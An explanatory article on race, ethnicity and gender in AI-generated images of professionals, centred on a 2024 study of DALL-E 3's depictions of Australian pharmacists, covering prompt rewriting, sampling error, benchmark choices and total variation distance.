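# Race, ethnicity and gender in AI-generated images of professionals, with pharmacists as the test case

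## How an image model comes to draw a person nobody described

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. If the prompt asks for a person, the model has to supply many details that the user left out. The prompt "a pharmacist" specifies only an occupation, but a realistic picture of a pharmacist needs a face. That face will have a skin colour, and most viewers will see it as a man's or a woman's and form some idea of the person's age and ethnic background.

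Since about 2022, researchers have been counting the races and genders that image models draw when a prompt doesn't specify them, and the results are often very lopsided. In a 2024 study, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew every individual Australian pharmacist as a light-skinned man, although about 64% of the country's pharmacists are women. That female majority makes pharmacy a good test case, because a model that draws only men can't just be copying the workforce, as it might be for a mostly male job.

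In this research, a prompt is neutral when it asks for a person or role without naming gender, race, ethnicity or age. A model's default portrayal is the mix of apparent genders, races and skin tones it produces over many runs of a neutral prompt.

### From the prompt to a face

A language model may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, DALL-E 3 always worked this way, and customers could not turn the step off. Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt transformation* gives the goal as "more diverse and higher-quality images". In its example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" becomes a full paragraph that adds a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Rewriting "a pharmacist" in the same way could add a counter and a white coat, and also a gender or an ethnicity. Newer systems still rewrite prompts. OpenAI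 tells developers that the chat model handling an image request will revise the prompt automatically, and it lets them read the revised text. Without that text, an auditor cannot tell whether the pharmacist is a woman because of the image model or because of the rewritten prompt.

In the next step, encoding, software splits the text into short pieces, and a neural network turns each piece into a long list of numbers. These numbers capture how the word relates to others in the training material, so "pharmacist" gets numbers similar to those for "chemist" and "dispensary". They can already reflect the kinds of people who tended to accompany the word in training. They have no separate field for gender that stays empty when the user doesn't mention it.

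*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) studied image generators that rely on a large language model to interpret the prompt. The researchers decoded the language model's version of each neutral prompt into readable text, then compared the demographic traits in that text with those in the finished picture. For prompts about occupations, the two agreed 64% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, but it suggests that the language model often determines some of the person's demographic traits before the image is generated.

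Then the system makes the picture. Many image generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, developers take a captioned picture, mix random noise into it and have a network estimate the noise. If x₀ is the clean picture and ε the noise, the network receives

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean picture) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as t grows. The network also receives the step t and the encoded caption, and training shrinks the squared difference between its estimate and the true ε. To generate a new picture, the program runs this backwards. It starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes a portion, and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the image and leave it to a further network to expand the result into pixels.

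At the first step, the noise is compatible with almost any pharmacist, so the network's best estimate is a blur, roughly an average of all the images that fit the caption. As the network removes the noise, random features of the starting pattern push the estimate in one direction or another. Each step builds on the one before, and none explicitly selects a gender. Broad layout tends to settle early and fine detail late, so the outline of the head and the general colouring are usually in place well before the eyelashes.

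Some generators produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence, instead of by removing noise. These models are called autoregressive, and OpenAI has confirmed that the image model it built into GPT-4o is one of them, according to the Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*. Reading the prompt and drawing the picture have also become less separate. Google built one of its recent image models on Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* documentation. In an autoregressive system, chance usually enters with each new piece, whereas in a diffusion model it comes from the starting noise. With either kind, a user who repeats the prompt gets a different pharmacist.

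### One picture is one draw

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* contains a harmless example of a model adding details the prompt didn't specify. OpenAI asked for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship, without describing the trophy. It ran the prompt at three settings that control how much the model plans ahead. The trophy had a crown at the low setting and a laurel wreath at the medium setting. But OpenAI shows only one picture per setting, and a second run at the low setting might also have produced a wreath.

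Gender and skin colour raise the same difficulty. For any given prompt a model has a probability distribution over possible pictures, and each run is a draw from it. Where a language model rewrites the prompt first, there are two random stages, and the chance of seeing a woman is

P(woman | prompt) = Σ P(rewrite | prompt) · P(woman | rewrite)

summed over all the rewrites that might occur. To take invented numbers, suppose the rewriter produces "a female pharmacist" in 30% of runs and "a male pharmacist" in 20%, and leaves gender open in the other half. Suppose also that the image model obeys explicit instructions and draws women in only 10% of the open cases. Women then make up 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10, or 35%, of the pictures. The company could move that figure a long way by editing the rewriter's instructions, without touching the image model.

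A single picture is therefore very weak evidence of bias. A model that drew women at exactly the Australian rate of 64% would still draw a man in 36% of runs. Ten men in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that happening with such a model is 0.36¹⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, if the runs are independent.

The number of images a study needs depends on what it is trying to measure. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Raza, Powers and colleagues generated ten images for each combination of model, occupation and prompt type. With a neutral prompt, seven of DALL-E 3's ten chief executives were women. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 35% to 93%, so the model could favour men or draw women nearly every time. Small samples can also miss small groups. A group that appears in 10% of a model's images will be absent from a set of ten about 35%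 of the time. Raza and colleagues call their work a pilot, and *A Friendly Face* (2023), an earlier study of under-specified prompts, had already ended with a call for larger samples.

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, audited two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, running four neutral prompts 400 times on each for a total of 3,200 pictures. Balestrio kept the makers' default settings and did not fix the random seed, the number that sets the starting point for a model's randomness. A face-analysis program then classified each person as a man or a woman. With 400 pictures, a share near 64% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

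| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The OpenAI model drew 70.6% men overall and the Google model 93.7% women, so the pooled figure of 61.5% women across all 3,200 pictures describes neither model. Replacing "a human being" with "someone" in the prompt turned the OpenAI model's near-total male majority into a clear female one. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports similar results from several phrasings, such as "a photo of X" and "a photo of the face of X", but Balestrio's figures are a reason not to count on that. The default portrayal depends on both the model and the prompt, so an audit that uses only one phrasing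 may be measuring the effect of that phrasing.

Apparent race barely moved. The program classified about 96% of the people from each model as white, whatever the prompt.

### Describing people who do not exist

A generated pharmacist has no ancestry or gender identity, so researchers can record only apparent race and apparent gender, the categories that a viewer or a program assigns to the depicted person. Balestrio treats these labels as consistent proxies, not as the truth about anyone, and the program used could label gender only as man or woman. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used a different program and allowed it to give no answer. That program assigned no gender to 142 of 1,016 pictures from DALL-E 3, cases that a forced choice between man and woman would hide.

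Skin tone is the colour of the depicted skin, which people can rate on a scale and software can compute from pixels. It is separate from racial category, since it varies widely among people whom viewers would put in the same one.

Some writers prefer the word "racialised" for someone whom others, by social convention, treat or depict as belonging to a race. The term emphasises what viewers and institutions do. It suits generated people well because the picture doesn't show a real person whose race a viewer could get right or wrong.

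An intersectional analysis looks at combinations of traits. What happens to Black women, for example, may not follow from what happens to women in general or to Black people in general.

### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

People who call an image model biased may mean different things. Often they mean that it shows a group too rarely, as DALL-E 3 did with women in its images of Australian pharmacists. The evidence for this kind of bias is a count of the people shown, compared with some view of what the count should have been.

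A group can appear often in a model's pictures and still be stereotyped. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* compared DALL-E's pictures for "A family in Kenya" and "A family in California", and found signs of poverty in the Kenyan pictures that the Californian ones lacked. Counting Kenyans would not have revealed this, because the prompt had asked for them. Balestrio's audit contains a subtler example. Women appeared often in the Google model's pictures, but the average apparent age across its output was 26.5. Balestrio also noticed that in both models' images women often wore visible make-up such as blush, and men much less often.

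The system may also work less well for some people. The best-known evidence comes from software that classifies faces. As Balestrio recounts, the *Gender Shades* audit by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that commercial programs for guessing gender from a photograph were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong more than 30% of the time on darker-skinned women. Image generators can similarly fail to draw the person requested. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), researchers asked DALL-E 2 for a "black mail carrier" and got white people. When they named a gender along with the occupation, 5% of the pictures showed the other gender. Image quality also tended to be better for whichever gender dominated the images from gender-neutral prompts, so a user who asked for the less usual person could get a worse picture.

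Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged. A developer could raise the share of women among generated pharmacists to 64% by adding the word "female" to enough prompts, but every one of those women might still look 25 and wear heavy makeup.

### The generators in use in late 2026

At the end of 2026, most people are likely to encounter image generators inside the large chat assistants. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 to all ChatGPT users on 8 September. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's models produce more than 3 billion images a week, including those developers make with its GPT-Image models. By early December, OpenAI's developer documentation also covered a newer model, GPT-Image-2.6.

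Google's image models are nicknamed Nano Banana. According to Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* page, Nano Banana is free in the Gemini app, but version 2.1 is reserved for paying subscribers. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google began moving Google Pics, a separate tool for making and editing images, to version 2.1 on 16 November.

Most published audits tested older systems. Those from 2022 to 2024 covered Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, and successive versions of DALL-E. In 2025, Raza and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 again, alongside Google's Imagen 4 and three other models. Balestrio's audit tested the most recent models, those current in January 2026, but OpenAI and Google have both released newer ones since.

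Percentages measured on older models may not hold for newer ones. In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, where the prompts described the subject only as "a human", Stable Diffusion XL produced 1,001 men in 1,016 pictures. Two years later, Google's model drew women almost as consistently. The two studies used different prompts and different labelling programs, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large reversal. Apparent race did not change steadily between models either. The first study's labelling program classed 89% of the people from Stable Diffusion XL as white but only 49% of those from DALL-E 3, well below the 96% that Balestrio found in both of the newer models.

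Researchers are losing the chance to repeat old tests of DALL-E 3. Microsoft retired the model on Azure on 4 March 2026, and existing installations there no longer work.

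## What DALL-E 3 drew when asked for Australian pharmacists

Geoff Currie, George John and Johnathan Hewis of Charles Sturt University in Australia published the pharmacist study in 2024 in the *International Journal of Pharmacy Practice*, under the title *Gender and ethnicity bias in generative artificial intelligence text-to-image depiction of pharmacists*. They used DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, which can reword a request before passing it on.

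*Studies Reveal Gender and Ethnicity Biases in AI-Generated Images*, by Cuevas Crespo, describes a set of 40 DALL-E 3 images, 30 showing one person each and 10 showing several people. Its sample images show six Australian roles: a pharmacist with no stated speciality, a community pharmacist, a hospital pharmacist, a research pharmacist, a pharmacy student and an academic. Two reviewers independently recorded the apparent gender, age, ethnicity, skin tone and build of each person in every image.

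All 30 people who appeared alone were men with light skin. When people in group images are included, 69% were men and 29.7% were women, and the reviewers had probably marked the remaining 1% or so as unclear. Of everyone drawn, 93.5% had light skin. The other 6.5% had a mid skin tone and nobody had a dark one, according to Cyber Daily's *Australian researchers reveal gender bias in GenAI image creation* (2024).

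The 29.7% figure for women is a share of the people depicted, so a picture of ten pharmacists counts ten times. Currie described it to Cyber Daily as a share of "generated images", which is slightly different. *‘Not representative of the diversity of pharmacists in Australia’*, an article in the Australian pharmacy trade publication AJP, says that generative AI portrays "nearly all pharmacists as white and male". That fits the single portraits but overstates the share of men in the study as a whole.

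### What 30 men in a row can establish

If the 30 portraits are independent and each has the same probability p of showing a woman, the chance of getting no women is (1 − p)³⁰. If p is 64%, women's share of the workforce, that chance is about 1 in 20 trillion. Even if p is 50%, it is about 1 in a billion, so chance can't explain the result.

It doesn't follow that DALL-E 3 never drew a woman when asked for one Australian pharmacist. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data comes from setting the chance of an all-male set to 5%:

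(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The true rate could therefore have been anywhere from zero to roughly one woman in ten.

This calculation treats the portraits as 30 runs of one prompt, but they covered several roles. If they were split evenly over six roles, each role would have five portraits, and five men in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 45% women. The 9.5% limit still applies to the average across roles, though individual roles could be far from it. This is because, for any given average, an all-male set is most likely when every role has the same rate. If DALL-E 3 drew women in 45% of its pictures of pharmacy students and in none of the others, it would still produce 30 men about one time in 20. So the study can't show whether the model's rate of drawing women differed between students and hospital pharmacists.

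Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used much larger samples to study gender in 20 other occupations. They ran five phrasings of each prompt on four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 20 images per phrasing. They put the margin of error at about 20 percentage points for 20 images and 10 points for 100. The share of men also varied across the five phrasings, with a standard deviation that averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points, depending on the version. Random variation between sets of 20 images would account for a good part of that, but probably not all of it.

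The 30 portraits are weaker evidence about skin tone, because a group that made up 5% of the model's output would be missing from about 21% of sets that size.

The portraits also may not have been independent. If the researchers made several requests in one ChatGPT conversation, the earlier requests could have influenced how the chat model worded the next prompt for DALL-E 3.

### Why the group pictures gave a different answer

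All the women in the study, and everyone with a mid skin tone, appeared in group pictures. The pooled 29.7% therefore depends on how many group pictures and how many portraits the researchers chose to make, and it would have been zero with portraits alone.

The share of women within the groups depends on how many people those ten pictures contained. If that number is G, the share is

0.297 × (30 + G) / G

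If each group picture showed ten people (G = 100), women made up about 39% of the groups. If each showed 20, women made up 34%. Their share would reach the real 64% only if the groups averaged fewer than three people, so women were almost certainly a minority in the group pictures too.

The same gap between portraits and groups appears in two other 2024 studies led by Currie, both of which used DALL-E 3. Currie and Hewis wrote the companion study, *Gender bias in generative artificial intelligence text-to-image depiction of medical students*, with Josie Currie and Sam Anderson. Currie, Chandra and Kiat wrote *Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence When Representing Cardiologists*.

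| | Pharmacists | Medical students | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits of one person | 30 | 33 | 32 |
| Men in those portraits | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Group pictures | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Women among all people drawn | 29.7% | 39.9% | 14.0% |
| Women in the real Australian group | 64% | 54.3% | 15% |
| Light skin among all people drawn | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

Some of the medical student figures in Cuevas Crespo's article are inconsistent. The article gives a total of 448 people, but its 33 individuals and 417 group members make 450. It also says 92% of the 33 individual portraits showed men, which is impossible because 30 men would be 91% and 31 would be 94%. With either count, at most three of the portraits showed women, compared with roughly 42% of the people in the groups.

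Women made up 29.7% of the pharmacists and 39.9% of the medical students, but the difference may be due largely to the mix of portraits and group images. Portraits showed almost no women, and they made up only 7% of the medical students counted because the groups averaged about 30 people each. If the pharmacist groups averaged ten people, portraits made up 23% of the pharmacists counted. The portraits alone don't show a difference between the occupations either, because a gap between no women in 30 and two or three in 33 could easily arise by chance.

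The gap may arise because a portrait shows only one person. If the system tended to draw the most likely pharmacist each time, and men were only slightly more likely in its training, every portrait could still show a man. A group picture can also include less likely people. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and ChatGPT may also have worded requests for groups differently, such as by asking for a mix of men and women.

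The cardiologist study shows how a pooled figure can mislead. Women were 14% of the people drawn and are about 15% of Australian cardiologists, but Currie, Chandra and Kiat call the match most probably a coincidence. The portraits support this view. All 32 showed men, which would happen only about once in 180 attempts if each had a 15% chance of showing a woman. The overall figure was close to the workforce share because the group images had a slightly higher proportion of women than the workforce, which offset their absence from the portraits.

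The figure for portraits is probably more relevant to someone who wants a picture for a leaflet or a slide. Currie, Chandra and Kiat expect people outside the profession to ask mostly for images of individuals, and those images varied the least.

### Counting people who share a picture

The people in a group picture share a prompt, any rewording of that prompt, and starting noise. If ChatGPT adds "a diverse team" to a request for a picture of ten people, the change affects all ten. Ten people in one picture therefore usually provide less information than ten people in separate pictures.

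Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n people come from pictures containing m people on average, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. Here ρ measures how much more alike people in the same picture are than people from different pictures. It is 0 if sharing a picture makes no difference and 1 if everyone in a picture has the same gender.

The 12 pictures of cardiologist groups showed 111 people, 20 of them women. Currie, Chandra and Kiat give a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 26.2% for the share of women, using the usual formula, which treats the 111 people as independent. If the correlation between people in the same picture (ρ) is assumed to be 0.2, the effective sample size would be only about 42, and the interval would widen to roughly 9% to 32%.

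The correction can also go the other way. If the model put two women into almost every group, the number of women would vary less from picture to picture than it would if each person were drawn independently, and ρ would be negative. The estimated share of women would then be more precise than the simple formula suggests. Checking this requires the number of women in each picture, which gives only ten data points for the pharmacist study.

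### "Typical" and "Australian"

Cuevas Crespo's caption describes the pictures as showing "typical pharmacists in Australia". Both "typical" and "Australia" could have affected the result, although neither specifies a gender or an ethnicity.

The cardiologist prompts read "Create an image of a typical ……" followed by the speciality. Asking for a typical member of a profession is different from asking for a random one. Most Australian pharmacists are women, so an illustrator who knew this and was asked for a typical one could reasonably draw a woman every time. If the pharmacist prompts used the same wording, it might help explain why the portraits were so uniform, but not why they were all male.

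The word "Australian" is more likely to have affected skin colour. In May 2024, Leaver and Srdarov gave 55 short prompts about Australia to five image generators, including DALL-E 3, and collected about 700 images using the tools' default settings. In *'Australiana' images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, they report that all the men drawn for "an Australian father" were white. "An Australian mother" usually produced a white, blonde woman at home with a baby. Adobe's Firefly, however, drew only Asian women. No tool drew a First Nations mother unless the prompt asked for one.

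The pictures of houses fit the same pattern. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI drew a suburban brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front. Leaver and Srdarov saw similar differences in all the tools. They tried the two prompts again in August 2025, using ChatGPT with GPT-5, and got a red-brick family home and a hut in the outback. They got only one picture per prompt, but the result suggests that the contrast persisted beyond the 2024 models.

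These results show what tends to appear when a prompt says "Australian", but measuring the word's effect would require the same prompts without it. The cardiologist study offers a partial comparison, because its listed prompts name no country. DALL-E 3 still produced a nearly uniform set, with light skin in 31 of the 32 portraits. Light skin didn't always mean that a portrait looked white to the reviewers, who classed 29 of the 32 as Caucasian.

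Naming a place or an institution in a prompt can strongly affect the apparent ethnicity of the people in the image. BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* describes a British analysis of 24 ChatGPT images of doctors. Prompts that mentioned the "UK" produced only white doctors, while prompts that mentioned the "NHS", the country's public health service, produced only doctors from ethnic minorities. The two terms refer to much the same workforce, and 58% of doctors on the UK specialist register in 2024 identified as white. With so few images, the real difference could be smaller, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

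### The same model drawing mostly women

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, got almost the opposite gender result from DALL-E 3. They used OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers, to make 50 pictures for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them job titles such as "a Doctor". The prompts did not include pharmacists. Women outnumbered men for 28 of the 30 prompts and made up 82% of the surgeons. With 50 pictures, the 95% interval for that figure is about 69% to 90%.

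The API also returned the revised prompts. In one case, the system had expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman with a stethoscope in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s. The rewriting step therefore set gender and ethnicity before the image model started work.

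Hammad and Sowah contrast their 82% with the 29.7% from Charles Sturt University and suggest that OpenAI may have changed its system between the two studies. But their prompts asked for one person, so the fairer comparison is with the pharmacist portraits, where the figure was zero and the disagreement is even larger.

An update by OpenAI is only one possible explanation for the difference. One team used ChatGPT and the other used the API, which may have reworded prompts differently. One asked for Australians while the other named no country, and they asked for different occupations. Neither team varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. The comparison does rule out a general claim that DALL-E 3 drew health professionals as men.

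Images of medical students provide a similar counterexample. In *Portrayal of Medical Students in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images*, Bui, Onuh and colleagues (2026) examined 300 pictures they had made in early 2023 with DALL-E 2, the previous version, from the prompt "medical student". Women made up 76% of the students pictured, compared with 54% of people entering American medical schools. In the Australian portraits, which were made with a different model and prompt, at least 30 of 33 students were men.

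The racial skew was more consistent than the gender split. Both sets of images mostly showed people classed as white or light-skinned, while the share of women ranged from a small minority to a large majority. Bui and colleagues classed 74% of the students in their images as white, compared with 53% of real entrants. The Australian study's figure for light skin was higher, at 92%, although skin tone and race are different measures.

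### Pharmacists since 2024

No one appears to have published a repeat of the pharmacist study with a newer image model. FE News's *AI most likely to under-represent women in life sciences roles, research finds* describes the closest equivalent, a test by Access Education, an education technology company. Women made up 38.6% of the pharmacists in the AI-generated images, compared with 62% in the real workforce. This was the largest shortfall of women among the jobs the company examined. The image percentage could come from a sample as small as 35 men and 22 women, and a company's publicity is weaker evidence than a study with a published method. Still, like the Australian study, the test found that the images under-represented women, though by much less.

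Gupta and Brown also tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, but on only five occupations, with 20 images each. Nursing was the only health profession among them. The model drew 65% of the nurses as women, with a margin of error of about 21 points, while 87% of actual American nurses were women.

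## Biased compared with what

Researchers judge whether a set of pictures is biased by comparing the people in it with a benchmark distribution, a real or desired mix of people. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) reviewed the possible benchmarks in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* and found that researchers rarely justify their choice.

Researchers studying occupations usually compare the images with the workforce of a particular country, as in the pharmacist study. They could instead use the country's general population, which shows whether the pictures resemble the people pharmacists serve. Others use equal shares. Richter and colleagues describe a test by Cho, Zala and Bansal that scores a model by its distance from 50% for each gender and 10% for each of ten skin tones. The remaining option is an aspirational mix, which someone chooses for the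 effect they hope the pictures will have. For example, an engineering school might want most of its generated engineers to be women so that more girls apply.

Different benchmarks can lead to very different images. For ten chief executives, Richter and colleagues suggest that matching the workforce would mean showing one woman, equal shares would mean five, and deliberate over-representation could mean ten.

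Benchmarks based on the general population and on equal shares are nearly the same for gender but not for race. An equal share also depends on the number of racial categories, since it is 25% with four and about 17% with six.

### Pharmacists in four countries

Official figures for Australia agree closely on gender. *Perceptions of pharmacists on the quality of automated blood pressure devices* (Picone, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) reproduces national statistics in which 63% of pharmacists are women. In the Pharmacy Board of Australia's *2023/24 annual summary*, women are 64.4% of 38,610 registered pharmacists. According to Jobs and Skills Australia's *2515 pharmacists*, a government labour-market profile, women held 66% of pharmacist jobs in 2025, compared with 48% of jobs in all occupations. The Pharmacy Board and Jobs and Skills Australia figures for pharmacists cover slightly different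 people, because the register includes pharmacists who aren't practising.

Women made up 61.9% of registered pharmacists in Great Britain in 2017, according to *Exploring the career choices of White and Black, Asian and Minority Ethnic women pharmacists* (Howells, Bower and Hassell, 2017). Of those who reported their ethnicity, 49% came from ethnic minorities, most of them Asian. The share of women was higher in South Africa, at 66.3% in May 2025, according to *Assessing the knowledge, practices and collaborative readiness of community pharmacists' management* (Modau, Constantinou and Orchard, 2026). White people were the largest racial group on the South African register, at 40.2%, followed by Black Africans at 34.6%.

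In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, men made up 78% of all pharmacists and 89.2% of community pharmacists in 2021, according to *An analysis of pharmacy workforce capacity in Saudi Arabia* (Almaghaslah, 2023). The government had only recently eased restrictions that kept women out of community pharmacies. Women's share of the profession rose from 12% in 2016 to 22% in 2021.

For Indigenous Australians, the workforce and the general population give very different benchmarks. The Pharmacy Board of Australia (2025) counted 123 pharmacists who identify as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, or 0.3% of the profession, while Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up nearly 4% of the population. A model that matched the workforce would include at least one Indigenous pharmacist in about 9% of sets of 30 portraits, compared with roughly 70% for a model that matched the population. A viewer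 couldn't reliably tell from the pictures whether a model matched either benchmark, because many Indigenous people don't look the way outsiders expect.

The board's annual summary lists no other ethnic categories and does not report skin tone. The finding that 93.5% of the generated pharmacists had light skin therefore can't be compared directly with the register, and the case for racial bias relies on a less direct comparison than the case for gender bias.

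### Why pharmacists make a sharp test

The defence that a model is only reflecting reality can be hard to refute for a mostly male job. The cardiologist study included eight portraits of interventional cardiologists, who treat the heart through thin tubes threaded into blood vessels, and all eight were men. Women hold only 4.8% of these posts in Australia, so a model that matched the workforce exactly would draw eight men about two times in three. For eight portraits of Australian pharmacists, the chance that all would be men is about 1 in 3,900.

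The British and South African workforces can't explain an all-male set of pharmacists either. Most pharmacists in both are women, so a set with no women isn't amplification in the usual sense, which would exaggerate the real majority. The Saudi pharmacist workforce as a whole wouldn't explain the result, since a random draw of 30 would be all men only about once in 1,700 attempts. Only Saudi community pharmacies come close, at about 1 in 31.

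The British figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of white men. Howells and colleagues report that 45% of women pharmacists came from ethnic minorities. If the people who reported their ethnicity were typical of the register, about 17% of British pharmacists were white men, 34% white women, 28% minority women and 21% minority men. A model that drew a white man by default would be depicting the smallest of these four groups.

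DALL-E 3 could still have reflected something else, such as the photographs and captions in its training data. Old pictures could matter, because women were just 19% of registered pharmacists in Britain in 1964.

### Putting a number on the gap

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If P is the mix in the pictures and Q is the benchmark, then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

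where the sum runs over all the categories x. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The half is there because anyone missing from one category appears as a surplus in another, and would otherwise count twice.

Cuevas Crespo gives the pharmacist study's pooled shares as 69% men and 29.7% women. The remaining 1.3% can go into an "unclear" category, which is empty in the register. Against the 2023/24 workforce, the distance is

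½ × (|0.690 − 0.356| + |0.297 − 0.644| + |0.013 − 0|) = ½ × 0.694 = 0.347

So about 35 of every 100 people in the pictures would have to change category for the mix to match the workforce. The same calculation gives the distances from other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Women in the benchmark | Distance, all people drawn | Distance, single portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023/24 | 64.4% | 0.35 | 0.64 |
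| Great Britain, 2017 | 61.9% | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| South Africa, 2025 | 66.3% | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Saudi Arabia, all pharmacists, 2021 | 22.0% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Saudi Arabia, community pharmacists, 2021 | 10.8% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Equal shares | 50.0% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The gender split among DALL-E 3's "Australian" pharmacists was closer to that of the Saudi workforce than to that of any of the other workforces. The pooled images are as far from an equal gender split as they are from the split in Saudi community pharmacies, although they show too few women for the first comparison and too many for the second. The measure gives the size of a gap but not its direction, so a model that drew 99% women would be as far from the Australian workforce as the pooled images were.

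Small samples also inflate the distance. Even if a model drew women at exactly the Australian workforce's rate, sets of 30 portraits would differ from the workforce by about 0.07 on average, by chance. That is small compared with 0.64, but it would matter when comparing two fairly accurate models.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) use total variation distance to compare the apparent race of generated people with US census figures. They point out that this single number makes models easy to compare, but only after someone has decided what the racial mix should be.

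### When the benchmarks disagree about the same pictures

In the cardiologist study, 86% of the people drawn were men, and the difference from the Australian workforce was not statistically significant (p = 0.7342). That p-value means that a model drawing women at the workforce's rate of 15% would differ from that rate by at least as much in about 73% of samples that size. Currie, Chandra and Kiat still call the result gender bias. They also write that the study demonstrated "no such bias" for cardiologists, then a few sentences later describe a significant bias in the group pictures.

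The two statements make more sense if they rest on different benchmarks. The first benchmark is the current cardiology workforce. The second seems to be what the researchers want the pictures to achieve. They note that about half of medical students are women, that a white, male image can put women off cardiology, and that making women more visible could help. Pictures that matched the workforce exactly would still fall short of that second benchmark. But the researchers could have used the all-male portraits to argue that the pictures are biased, without changing benchmarks.

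Comparisons with the workforce and with equal shares conflict even more clearly in ophthalmology. For *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked four image generators for a "profile photo" of an ophthalmologist "in North America". They collected 1,000 pictures, 25 from each generator for each of ten subspecialties. Men made up 69% of the people pictured, compared with 73% of ophthalmologists in the US and 71% in Canada. The share of men was therefore slightly below that of either workforce but far above half.

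The generators also varied widely around the average. DALL-E 3 drew 79% men and xAI's Grok-2 drew 84%, both above the real share. Adobe's Firefly drew 54% and Midjourney 57%, both closer to an even split than the real share is.

The results for race were less ambiguous. The people pictured were 81% white, while the US profession is 69% white. Comparing the pictures with the general population would widen the gap, because Black, Latino and Native American people make up 31.5% of Americans but only 7% of ophthalmologists.

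Gandhi and colleagues argue that the right benchmark depends on what the picture is for. A picture meant to show the profession as it is should reflect the workforce, while one meant to make students feel welcome could reasonably be closer to equal shares. They also collected 1,000 pictures from search engines, 64% of which showed men. That comparison helps show whether AI makes the available pictures more skewed, since someone who needs a picture of an eye doctor might otherwise take one from a search.

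An equal split between men and women can also hide errors when a researcher pools several jobs. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* covers 1,200 pictures of hospital executives, including chief nursing officers, who are mostly women in reality. Men made up 50.3% of the pictures from Google's Imagen, compared with 69.5% for Midjourney and 86.5% for DALL-E. A model could produce Imagen's nearly equal split by drawing too many women as chief executives and too many men as chief nursing officers.

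### The case for matching the workforce

Many studies of occupations treat the workforce as the correct answer. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Someone who asks for "a pharmacist" and gives no other details wants to see pharmacists as they really are.
2. Over many pictures, showing pharmacists as they really are means showing each group in its real proportion.
3. Official statistics supply those proportions, so the developer doesn't have to decide what society ought to look like.
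4. Developers shouldn't give people a false impression of a profession when they could give an accurate one.

If all four are true, a model's default portrayal should match the workforce.

Richter and colleagues provide evidence about what users want. They asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in six groups, including chief executives, nurses and thieves. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of one of these groups and chose the one with the most appropriate mix of men and women. Every picture showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from none to ten.

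On average, both male and female participants chose gender mixes close to their own estimates of the real ones. The choice and the estimate matched exactly in 26% of responses and differed by only one person in many others. Only 5% of responses favoured equal numbers of men and women, and 12% favoured a majority of the less common gender. For chief executives, however, participants wanted a share of men about 14 percentage points lower than they estimated.

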